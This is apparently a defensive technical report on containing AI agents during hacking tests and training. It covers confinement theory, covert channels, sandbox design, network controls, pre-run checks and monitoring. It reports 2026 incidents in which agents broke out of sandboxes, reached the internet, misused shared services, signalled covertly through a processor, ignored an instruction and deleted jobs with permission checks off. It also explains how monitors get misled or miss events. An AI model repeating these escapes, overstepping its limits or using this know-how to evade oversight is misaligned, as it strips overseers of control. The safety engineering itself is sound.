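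Suppose a developer has a research model that can break into reasonably well-defended networks without help. Earlier versions sometimes went beyond the scope of their tasks.

| Moment | Evidence | Level | Safeguards required | Do not run if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The last tested version could hack; the current one may be better and may have learned to exploit loopholes | 3 | Software packages copied in beforehand; separate credentials for each run; new tests at fixed intervals | Any path out remains unexplained, the monitor is not working, or a scheduled test is overdue |
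| Evaluation with safeguards off | The model can hack, and the testers will tell it to | 4 | Fictional targets on the same isolated hardware; a way for the agent to abort; a person on duty who can stop the run | Nobody has tested the isolation from inside, a task has no known solution, or the test needs the live internet |
| Internal use | The finished version has passed tests of its abilities and behaviour, with safeguards on | 2 | Approved destinations only; narrow permissions; human approval before the agent sends anything outside the company | The agent could reach its own weights or important passwords, or there are too few responders for the expected alerts |

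Training gets level 3 because the team has no test results for the version running at any given moment. The team could justify level 2 for a small model that consistently fails simple hacking tasks, but not for this one. The evaluation gets the highest level even if it lasts only a day, because the testers have removed the safeguards and given the model a reason to attack. If they need to know how the model behaves on the live internet, they have to build a replica to test it on or leave the question unanswered.

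Internal use gets a lower containment level because staff need the agent to work with real systems. It may still carry more total risk than training, since it involves valuable data and many more sessions. If 1,000 clean, independent test sessions put the upper limit on out-of-scope attempts at 0.3% of sessions, and staff plan 100,000 sessions a month, the team should prepare for about ten attempts a day. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in one session in 200, that adds about 17 alerts a day. At two hours each, the attempts and false alarms would take responders about 53 hours a day. If responders have only 16 hours a day, the team should limit use to about 30,000 sessions a month.

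A separate reviewer, whose bonus and deadlines do not depend on the run, should approve each level and any later reduction. A release or near miss should stop the run until that reviewer understands the cause. Under these rules, OpenAI's ExploitGym test could not have started with a package service that had a route to the internet, and the alert of 27 June would have stopped it. This example relies on hindsight, and the rules would also have delayed many tests that caused no trouble. A team should expect delays every time it uses them.

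## What isolation can guarantee in principle

To remove every path out of a system, an operator first has to know what the paths are. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined this problem for a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants the result without anything being sent to the program's owner. Lampson warned that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves no sign that it happened.

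### Channels that nobody intended

Some leaks go through storage, such as when a program writes to a file that its owner can read later. Others use an output that the program is supposed to have. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to see and in which the program could encode data. Covert channels are harder to find because nobody designed them to carry information. For instance, a program affects how busy a shared computer is, and another program can observe the change. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power consumption as another example. Such signals are noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can send a message reliably through any nonzero effect, however small, although the message may take a long time.

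Total isolation would prevent all this, but a totally isolated program could not call any other program. Lampson called the rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed instead that any program called by a confined program must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. OpenAI's package service did not meet this requirement in July 2026, because it was neither confined nor safe to trust. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between runs, but the package service gave OpenAI's agents a way to keep one.

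Lampson suggested that the customer decide what goes into covert channels and that the operating system enforce the decision, for example by slowing the program down. This can reduce performance considerably, so a customer who accepts some leakage may prefer to limit how fast data can escape. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. A rate limit therefore protects weights far better than passwords. It also applies only to channels that someone has found, and Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find all of them in even a moderately complex system.

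In Lampson's example, the program's owner is waiting to receive the data it leaks. An AI agent would gain little from a covert channel if nobody outside were waiting for its messages, but other agents on the same machines could receive them. People who read the agent's ordinary output could also act on what it tells them.

### The cost of restricting output

An isolated system is useful only if someone reads its output, and that output is a channel through which the system can affect the outside world. Operators can limit how much information the channel carries. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million messages, but they carry far too little information to spell out a long persuasive argument. The number of bits does not measure the possible harm, however, since one wrong "yes"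 could be disastrous if the question is whether a new drug is safe.

Capability evaluations could, in principle, work with very little output. If testers only need to know whether an agent passed each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the results fit into 898 bits. However, a pass does not show how the agent got the flag. To detect reward hacking, someone has to read the transcripts, which are much longer and contain whatever the agent chose to write. Another AI model could read them instead, but the agent's text could mislead that model.

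### Proposals to confine a highly capable AI

To reduce the danger from AI systems much more intelligent than people, researchers proposed using them only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls such a system an Oracle AI, examines several ways of controlling it, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even behind perfect physical barriers, an oracle affects the world through its answers. If training rewards accurate predictions, for example, the oracle might predict a bank run because the prediction would cause one.

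A later proposal removes this incentive by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. In a randomly chosen fraction of cases, a machine hides the answer and later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them. This works only for questions whose answers a machine can score later, and the answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. It also assumes that training produces a system that responds only to the reward for the current question, which would be hard to confirm by testing.

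Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a confinement protocol that ranks levels of communication by how much information they let through. At the strictest level, people ask a few yes-or-no questions, and the container shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, to make it harder for the AI to send a message through their order. He also discussed which questions are safe to ask. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the system, and he thought nobody should ever let such an AI out.

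Very strict confinement would make most research impossible. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) therefore distinguishes three levels by cost. Light containment uses convenient tools such as sandboxes and firewalls. Medium containment adds moderate costs, such as those of specialised hardware or live outside supervision that the developer tests with drills. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get around it. Examples are the yes-or-no protocol and running the AI entirely in encrypted form, so that the computer never handles its data unencrypted. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, and the evaluations of 2026 mostly used tools that they would call light.

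They also checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They recommended combining different kinds of barrier and adding tripwires, which shut a system down when they detect signs of danger. Physically disconnecting the system from the internet would not be enough by itself, because an AI could still tamper with the test, the monitoring or the hardware.

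They also recommended that developers keep information about the containment from the AI, which they thought feasible because researchers control everything it learns from. This is much harder now because models learn from huge collections of text that include security manuals, and agents can look things up. OpenAI's agents, for example, knew the research paper on ExploitGym.

Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary way to make testing safe while researchers developed AI systems that would accept correction and act on human values. The same three researchers had warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing a system with human-level intelligence might itself be dangerous.

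### The AI-box role-plays

If people can open the container, the AI could try to persuade them to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, tested this in 2002 with a role-play by text message. He played an AI that wanted to get out, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, the original rules allowed two hours and barred the AI player from offering real-world inducements, such as money. The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let him out (Yudkowsky, 2002, *AI-Box Experiments*). He later played three more games and lost two.

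Yudkowsky was disputing the claim that nobody could talk a determined person into opening the box. One honest counterexample refutes this, and he had three. The games are much weaker evidence of how often gatekeepers would fail, because three successes in five independent games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and the volunteers were not a random sample of the people who might guard a real system.

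The rules also forbade either player to reveal what was said unless both agreed, and nobody has published the transcripts of Yudkowsky's games. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether his winning arguments would work on a real operator or worked only because it was a game, in which opening the box released nothing. They also cannot use the games to train gatekeepers. Some readers whom Yudkowsky quotes in *shut up and do the impossible* suspected that he had faked the results, but the gatekeepers' public statements make this unlikely.

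In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, and criticises Yudkowsky's rules. These results are self-reported too. A real gatekeeper's job could be harder, because an advanced AI might argue better than any human player, but an operator could make it easier by requiring several people to agree, keeping one of them hidden from the AI and limiting the AI's messages to a few words.

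AISI's incident is a better-documented case, in which a human maintainer resisted an agent's attempts at persuasion. Most of the releases in 2026 required no persuasion.

### Why no program can check every other program for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible even in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict whether it would itself stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

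The argument about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone. If T stops, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
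4. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and every I.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligent AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can run any program and that its input is as complex as the world. They call a system containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953, covering every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

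Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate checkers are possible, but with an error rate that may be very small and is never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but doubted that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

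### Restricting a particular system

The proof concerns a checker that must work for every program, but an operator has to decide about only one, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers "only" arbitrary programs.

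Work on very small abstract computers illustrates the difference. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 machines with five internal states that were thought, but not proved, to run forever. An online collaboration settled all the five-state cases in 2024, and a computer checked the proof. This is consistent with Turing's result, because the collaboration only had to settle a limited set of machines and could develop methods for the difficult ones.

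An operator can also refuse to run any program that a checker cannot prove safe. The checker would label each program safe, harmful or unknown, and it could be right about every program it labels safe without solving the halting problem. This approach will block some harmless programs, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of control, which requires allowing everything harmless. Blocking them makes the system less useful but does not make it less safe. At the extreme, an operator who runs nothing avoids all harm from the software.

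A time limit also helps, because an operator who ends every run after an hour knows that the software will stop then. But predicting how the software will affect people during that hour would require a good model of those people and of every system the software could reach. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

CSER's suggestion to build AI systems that do not run arbitrary programs is less convincing for today's agents, since a coding agent with a command line writes and runs new programs as part of its job. Its operator can instead restrict what those programs can affect. If a machine has no way to send email, no program on it can do so, so the operator does not need to predict which programs the agent will write.

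### Proving that a layer enforces its rules

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this idea to the software that passes an AI's actions to the outside world. In the design they study, a model can act only by choosing from a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and the software carries out or rejects each action. They prove that the software follows its rules whatever actions the model chooses, in any order. The proof assumes nothing about the model's intelligence, training or aims.

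At each step, the layer starts in state s, receives action a, produces an outside effect e and moves to state s′. A rejected action has no outside effect. The policy is a rule, written Π(s, a, e, s′), that is true only when the step is permitted. Moon and Varshney first prove by induction that a simplified model of the layer always obeys the policy. They show that the starting state is acceptable and that no action in an acceptable state can cause a forbidden effect or lead to an unacceptable state. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one.

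This is compatible with the undecidability result because the proof covers only one layer, which its designers made simple enough to analyse. Moon and Varshney demonstrated the method on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four types of action. The layer lets an agent read files only inside its assigned folder, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

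| Part of the system | What supports the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The AI model | No assumption; it may choose any action on the list |
| The layer that carries out or rejects actions | A machine-checked proof about a detailed model of the layer |
| The policy | The operator's judgement that it forbids the right things |
| Dafny, and the code that turns the model's output into an action | Trust that they work correctly |
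| Absence of any other way out | An assumption, which operators have to make true |
| Operating system, sandbox and hardware | Separate security measures outside the proof |

The most demanding assumption is that the agent has no way out except through the verified layer. A flaw in the operating system could let an agent bypass the layer without violating the theorem. Moon and Varshney cite a recently disclosed flaw in Linux that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Their model also leaves out timing and other side effects of computation, so it does not rule out Lampson's covert channels. They recommend keeping an ordinary sandbox underneath the verified layer.

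A proof can also be correct and establish almost nothing. Moon and Varshney used AI models to write the specifications and proofs, and tried two versions of the process on two agent programs. In one case, a safety rule was supposed to check a field that a model with access to the program's code had left empty. The rule was then true because it had nothing to apply to, and the result passed all three automatic quality checks. Someone still has to examine what the theorem claims, even if a computer has checked the proof.

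An agent can still do harm through permitted actions. The method cannot check whether a message is truthful, so an agent allowed to send email could still deceive the recipient. A policy can depend on earlier steps, for example by blocking email after an agent has read a confidential file, but the operator has to anticipate the combination. A verified layer that let agents contact OpenAI's package service would not have protected against flaws inside the service.

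The guarantee is strongest when the list of actions is short and specific. If one action is "run any command", the layer can follow its policy perfectly and still allow everything the command can do. Many hacking evaluations need such an action because agents have to write and run their own attack programs. Containment in those tests therefore depends mainly on the sandbox, the operating system and the network.

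## Building the sandbox and checking it before a run

The sandbox for a hacking test has to contain an agent that can run any command. Its builders have to decide how firmly to separate the agent's programs from the machine they run on, and then what those programs can access. Before each run, they need to confirm that the sandbox matches their plan.

### Container, virtual machine or separate network

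Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data. Containers separate programs but share the host machine's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can give one program control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the machine's hardware. A userspace kernel is a compromise between the two that intercepts a program's requests, handles most of them itself and makes only a limited set of its own requests to the host.

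Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products of these kinds. They ran the same small job on each and counted the types of request that reached the host's kernel. The container made 57 types, the userspace kernel 33, and the three lightweight virtual machines between 5 and 22. Fewer types of request give an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

The default settings of a product can matter as much as its type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested whether programs could reach 14 system features linked to past break-outs. Programs could reach 5 of them in the userspace kernel, 11 in the container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three virtual machines. A buyer who checked only that a product was a virtual machine would have missed these differences, although not every reachable feature is exploitable.

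Updates varied even more. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but some products that used the software went more than 471 days without adopting the newer version. An outdated version number is therefore an early sign of weakness that a team can check for in minutes. The comparison left out unpublished flaws and leaks through shared hardware. OpenAI's test agents later found both, along with ways out of virtual machines, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

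A virtual machine needs extra memory and takes a moment to start, and a userspace kernel slows down programs that make many requests. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm from a break-out. After the July incident, OpenAI required a lightweight virtual machine for everything that ran in the affected environment. The clearest sign of failure is activity on the host that no operator started. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers, and one then reached the internet.

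An air gap, which leaves a network with no physical link to the internet, would remove the need to trust filtering software. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security specialists thought the models with the strongest hacking abilities might need one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that research teams would then have to work at the data centres. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI added that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which depend on many outside tools and resources.

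These objections are stronger for training than for a short evaluation. A hacking test with a fixed set of tasks could run in one closed room, with all its software copied in beforehand. The air gap would fail if any device in the room could contact a server outside. To run the model there, the developer would also have to provide specialised processors and guard another copy of the weights, which is probably worth doing for a few of the most dangerous tests.

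### Outbound access denied by default

Most developers keep a physical connection and control it with rules. Under a deny-by-default rule, the network blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations that someone has approved. This is safer than blocking only a list of forbidden destinations, because traffic can still reach any harmful destination missing from the list.

Blocking outbound traffic by default protects only the machines the rule covers. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. The drive included setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where a connection left open by mistake led to the incidents it disclosed in July.

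Agents in a closed network can't use the live web. OpenAI has built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages that its agents can search and browse instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Saved pages go out of date, though, and they can't show how a real website would respond to an agent.

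Closing the network can also make a solvable task impossible. The OpenAI agent that got out on 20 September was answering a question about a blog post, and it looked for another route after its search tool returned nothing useful, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. After closing the network, teams should check that each task can still be solved.

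Every approved exception is a possible way out of the sandbox. After July, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying its test agents then found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI says it has since installed fixes and tightened the restrictions. Each exception should have a named owner, a stated reason and an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

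A team can find leaks before an agent does by running a small program in the sandbox that repeatedly tries to contact an outside server the team controls. If any message arrives, the block on outside connections has failed. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test its controls regularly.

The AI Security Institute also tightened its internet controls before resuming most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, so it lost some test results.

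### Credentials and shared services

Keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox prevents agents from obtaining and misusing them. Anthropic's rules for outside testers permit one connection, to the service that runs the model, and require the keys for that service to stay outside the sandbox. A gateway can hold the key and add it to each outgoing request. If the program that passes messages between the model and its tools also runs outside, the sandbox may need no outbound connection at all.

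The gateway is another component to maintain, and agents may attack it, so it should accept only the narrow type of request it was built for. A key found anywhere except at the gateway is a sign of failure. Teams can also plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research environment.

Separate runs should not share a service that any of them can write to. OpenAI has removed the package service that its agents misused in July, along with other potentially vulnerable shared services. A safer replacement is a fixed set of packages that runs can read but not change. Someone has to predict which packages the agents will need, and a run may have to be repeated if one is missing. A tester can check for leaks between runs by writing a random string in one and searching for it from another.

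Even without shared services, agents may share hardware. When OpenAI tested its containment during the training pause that began on 20 September, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through a processor. This was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. Engadget reports that OpenAI responded by adding checks for unauthorised collaboration to its monitoring. Giving each agent its own processor would prevent this leak, but if 20 agents normally share a machine, the test would need 20 times as many machines.

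### Network controls the agent cannot change

A firewall on the agent's machine offers little protection once the agent controls that machine. Trajectory Labs' agents, for example, disabled a mock network control. The firewall therefore has to be on equipment that the agent cannot administer.

OpenAI now applies network rules both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It has also added measures to stop agents, or services they have taken over, from changing the rules or creating new routes. The main drawback is delay, since researchers have to wait for someone else to approve a new destination. A mismatch between the rules in force and an approved copy on a separate system is a sign of failure, as is a control that stops reporting.

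Changes on this scale are expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

### Why layers have to fail separately

If a sandbox has three protective layers and each fails independently in one run out of 100, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one complete failure is about 1%.

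If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three layers at once, the chance of complete failure is about 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³. The first term is one in 1,000 and the second is less than one in a million, so the team should expect about ten complete failures in 10,000 runs. This is a simple version of the beta-factor model, which engineers use to assess nuclear plants. Beta is the share of failures with a common cause, here 0.1.

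A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the result, because it would reduce only the second term. Halving beta would halve the expected number of failures. To expect fewer than 0.1 failures in 10,000 runs, the team would have to reduce beta from 1 in 10 to less than 1 in 1,000.

The average also doesn't show that such failures cluster, since a wrong setting usually affects every run that uses it. Suppose the team divides its 10,000 runs into ten batches of 1,000, and each batch has a one in 1,000 chance of a setting that disables all its protection. The expected number of unprotected runs is still ten, but there is about a 99% chance that every run is protected and about a 1% chance that at least 1,000 are not. A check before each batch can therefore prevent 1,000 failures.

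Several layers of a sandbox can fail together if they depend on the same kernel or administrator password. Buying the layers from different suppliers doesn't always prevent this. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression component used by Node.js and Bun, which run programs, and by Envoy, which directs network traffic. A team could use Node.js inside its sandbox and Envoy at the boundary without realising that both contained the same flaw. The team therefore needs a list of the components in each layer, including those hidden inside other products.

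Each layer also needs testing by itself, since a working layer can hide a broken one. The team can switch off one layer at a time in a closed copy of the system and check that the others still block a connection. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

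### Checks before the run

In August 2026, Anthropic published rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. These organisations must verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. Frequent checks are necessary because research systems change constantly, and OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can together create a gap in the isolation.

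Anthropic's own tests support this rule. The company searched recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. Misconfigurations may therefore be a more common danger than break-outs, and they are much easier to check for.

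Anthropic's rules also require testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely. The test runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox, which contains the model if the first one fails. The second sandbox should be of a different type, because the same flaw could otherwise let the model out of both.

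Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. A hundred independent attempts without an escape would still be consistent with an escape rate of up to about 3%, or about 300 escapes in 10,000 attempts.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a much larger exercise. Teams of agents, running on the company's models with the strongest hacking abilities, attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details, which made this a harder test than an attack by uninformed agents would have been.

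According to the statement in ETV Bharat, the agents did not find a way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from the company's monitoring. This does not rule out routes that were harder to use or visible to monitoring, and the agents had found weaknesses in most of the remaining connections. Outside evaluators say they have not verified all the fixes, Diario TI reports. OpenAI also admits that future models may find other gaps, so a clean result should no longer be relied on once a more capable model arrives.

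Testers must also confirm that each task can be solved. The most convincing evidence is a solution that works inside the closed sandbox. For ExploitGym, a person would have to solve the 198 tasks that no model has solved, or the team would have to leave them out. Leaving them out would remove the hardest tasks, which show the limits of a model's ability. A team that includes a task with no known solution should at least let the agent report that the task is impossible and end the run.

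The prompt must state which targets, actions and network areas are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The claim would then be false, and an agent that believed it might conclude that the real internet is a simulation, as Anthropic's models repeatedly did in their reasoning.

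Instructions can also fail. The Tribune describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting an online form but submitted it anyway.

### Anthropic's rules and OpenAI's environment compared

| | Anthropic's rules for testers | OpenAI's rebuilt research environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow them | Outside organisations testing unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards; Anthropic says it follows them too | OpenAI's own research teams, with the strictest requirements for Astra and hacking-related work |
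| Internet access | None by default, except a connection to the model | No live internet for frontier training; saved web pages instead |
| Exceptions | Internet access if Anthropic and the tester conclude that they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs | Some connections needed to operate the system |
| Isolation | A hardened sandbox, with the type left to the tester | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network control |
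| Shared services | No specific rule | Removed, isolated or restricted |
| Escape testing | The model being tested tries to escape before the evaluation | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models attack the system continuously |
| Tasks and prompts | Every task must be solvable, and every prompt must state the scope | No equivalent rule in the August plan |

The differences reflect each company's incidents. Anthropic's models had an open connection and unclear limits, while OpenAI's agents used flaws in connected services. OpenAI's design does more to contain a determined agent, and Anthropic's rules do more to remove the reasons for leaving. Neither company has published evidence that its measures reduce the rate of incidents. The 20 September incident occurred while OpenAI was rebuilding its isolation, so even an ambitious design needs frequent checks.

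A small testing company could follow Anthropic's rules without rebuilding its whole network. The rules' main weakness is that they let the tester verify its own sandbox without requiring anyone else to repeat the check. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was the testing company involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so one tester's mistakes can affect several developers. Each developer should test a partner's isolation itself or pay a third party to do so.

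### What the production prompt can add

OpenAI tested whether instructions would have changed its agents' behaviour in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it replaced the short, generic prompt it uses for research models with the prompt and tool setup from Codex, its commercial coding agent. OpenAI's report says the tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure "can drop" to less than 1% of the baseline. Elsewhere, it attributes a similar reduction to ChatGPT's setup. The report doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

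A reduction of this size would still leave a serious risk. One per cent of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face is about seven, and a single agent had opened the way for the rest. The prompt might have had a greater effect in practice, because many agents joined after reading messages from others, but teams should not rely on this.

Instructions also work only if the model follows them. A different model, or the same one after further training, may respond differently to the same prompt. Some capability evaluations have to run without production safeguards. OpenAI says its commercial filters would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym as unsafe, so testers could not have measured the models' full abilities with them on.

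The prompt is still worth using whenever the test allows it. Suppose all the technical barriers fail in ten runs out of 10,000, and 5% of agents would attack an outside system if they could. The team should expect 0.5 attacks, or 0.005 if the prompt reduces that 5% to 0.05%. This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. An agent that ignores its instructions is probably also more likely to attack the barriers, so the real benefit would be smaller.

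OpenAI now relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the company is least certain how a model will behave. This is sensible because a network block can work even if the model doesn't behave as intended.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as that used in aviation or nuclear power. An outside reviewer could still ask for the following evidence and delay the run if any is missing.

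| What to check | Evidence to ask for | Do not start if |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation software | Product names, versions and dates of the latest security fixes | An important fix is missing |
| Outbound paths | A complete list, including logging and authentication, with an owner and reason for each | A path has no owner, or a test message reaches an unapproved server |
| Current settings | Results of a connection test from inside this sandbox | Anyone has changed the system since the test |
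| Credentials | A search of the sandbox for working passwords and keys | The agent can read one, or separate runs share one |
| Separation of runs | Results of writing a random string in one run and searching for it in another | The string turns up |
| Network controls | Attempts to change the rules from inside, using administrator rights | Any change succeeds |
| Individual layers | Results with each layer switched off in turn | The remaining layers let a connection through |
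| Common causes | A list of the components, passwords and services behind each layer | One fault could disable every layer |
| Escape testing | Transcripts, the model version and the number of attempts | The tested model was weaker than the one about to run, or an escape remains unexplained |
| Tasks | A solution that works inside the closed sandbox | A task has no known solution and the agent has no way to stop |
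| Prompt | The exact text that the agent will receive | It leaves out the scope, or makes claims about the network instead of giving instructions |
| Outside testers | Results of an isolation test by someone other than the tester | Only the company that built the sandbox has checked it |

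## Watching a run, stopping it and cleaning up after a release

A sandbox that passes every check can still fail once the agent starts work. Someone then has to notice the failure, stop the run and repair the damage. Several of the 2026 releases went unnoticed for days or months, so a team needs to decide beforehand what it will watch.

### What a team can watch

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
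|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Scanning, large transfers and connections to unapproved destinations | Misuse of a permitted connection |
| Host activity (the programs, files and accounts on each machine) | A program gaining administrator rights, or an account that nobody on the staff created | Harm on machines that the team does not control |
| The agent's actions and their results | A step outside the task's scope | Harm from steps that look ordinary |
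| Written reasoning | A plan, before the agent carries it out | Anything the model does not write down |

Ordinary security tools can monitor the network and the machines. Their alerts uncovered the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI, but only after agents had been active for days. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can give earlier warning. Before July, OpenAI did this mainly when staff used models for coding. The company is now extending it to all work in which a model has tools, and adding sensors to its research machines.

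Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents and found that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. But in the internal research model's transcript, the reasoning was the only part that the monitor flagged. A team therefore needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that judges the actions without it.

### Blocking live and reviewing later

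A live monitor checks each action before the system executes it. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests on the incident transcripts, the classifier reliably caught the behaviour.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, is more lenient because it blocks a dangerous action, gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Auto mode is instructed to allow legitimate hacking exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, so in a hacking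 test it is safer to end the task.

The classifiers in Anthropic's commercial models have the opposite problem of blocking hacking exercises altogether. That is the main reason they would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic tested. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. A monitor for hacking tests needs information about the task's scope to distinguish an attack on the permitted target from an attack on anyone else. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information.

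Later review cannot prevent anything, but it can use a slower and more capable model, read a whole transcript and connect events from different runs. Before July, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, one later-review monitor for internal traffic read every response from common types of agent that reason at length. Another read 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal tool use and about 0.02% of everything else.

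At such low rates, a monitor will probably miss a rare event. If five runs a day go badly wrong and the monitor reads 0.2% of all runs, it will read one of the bad runs about every 100 days on average. If it samples individual actions instead, it will see about four of the 1,881 actions in a run like Mythos 5's, and will have to recognise the problem from those.

Some agents run without any monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

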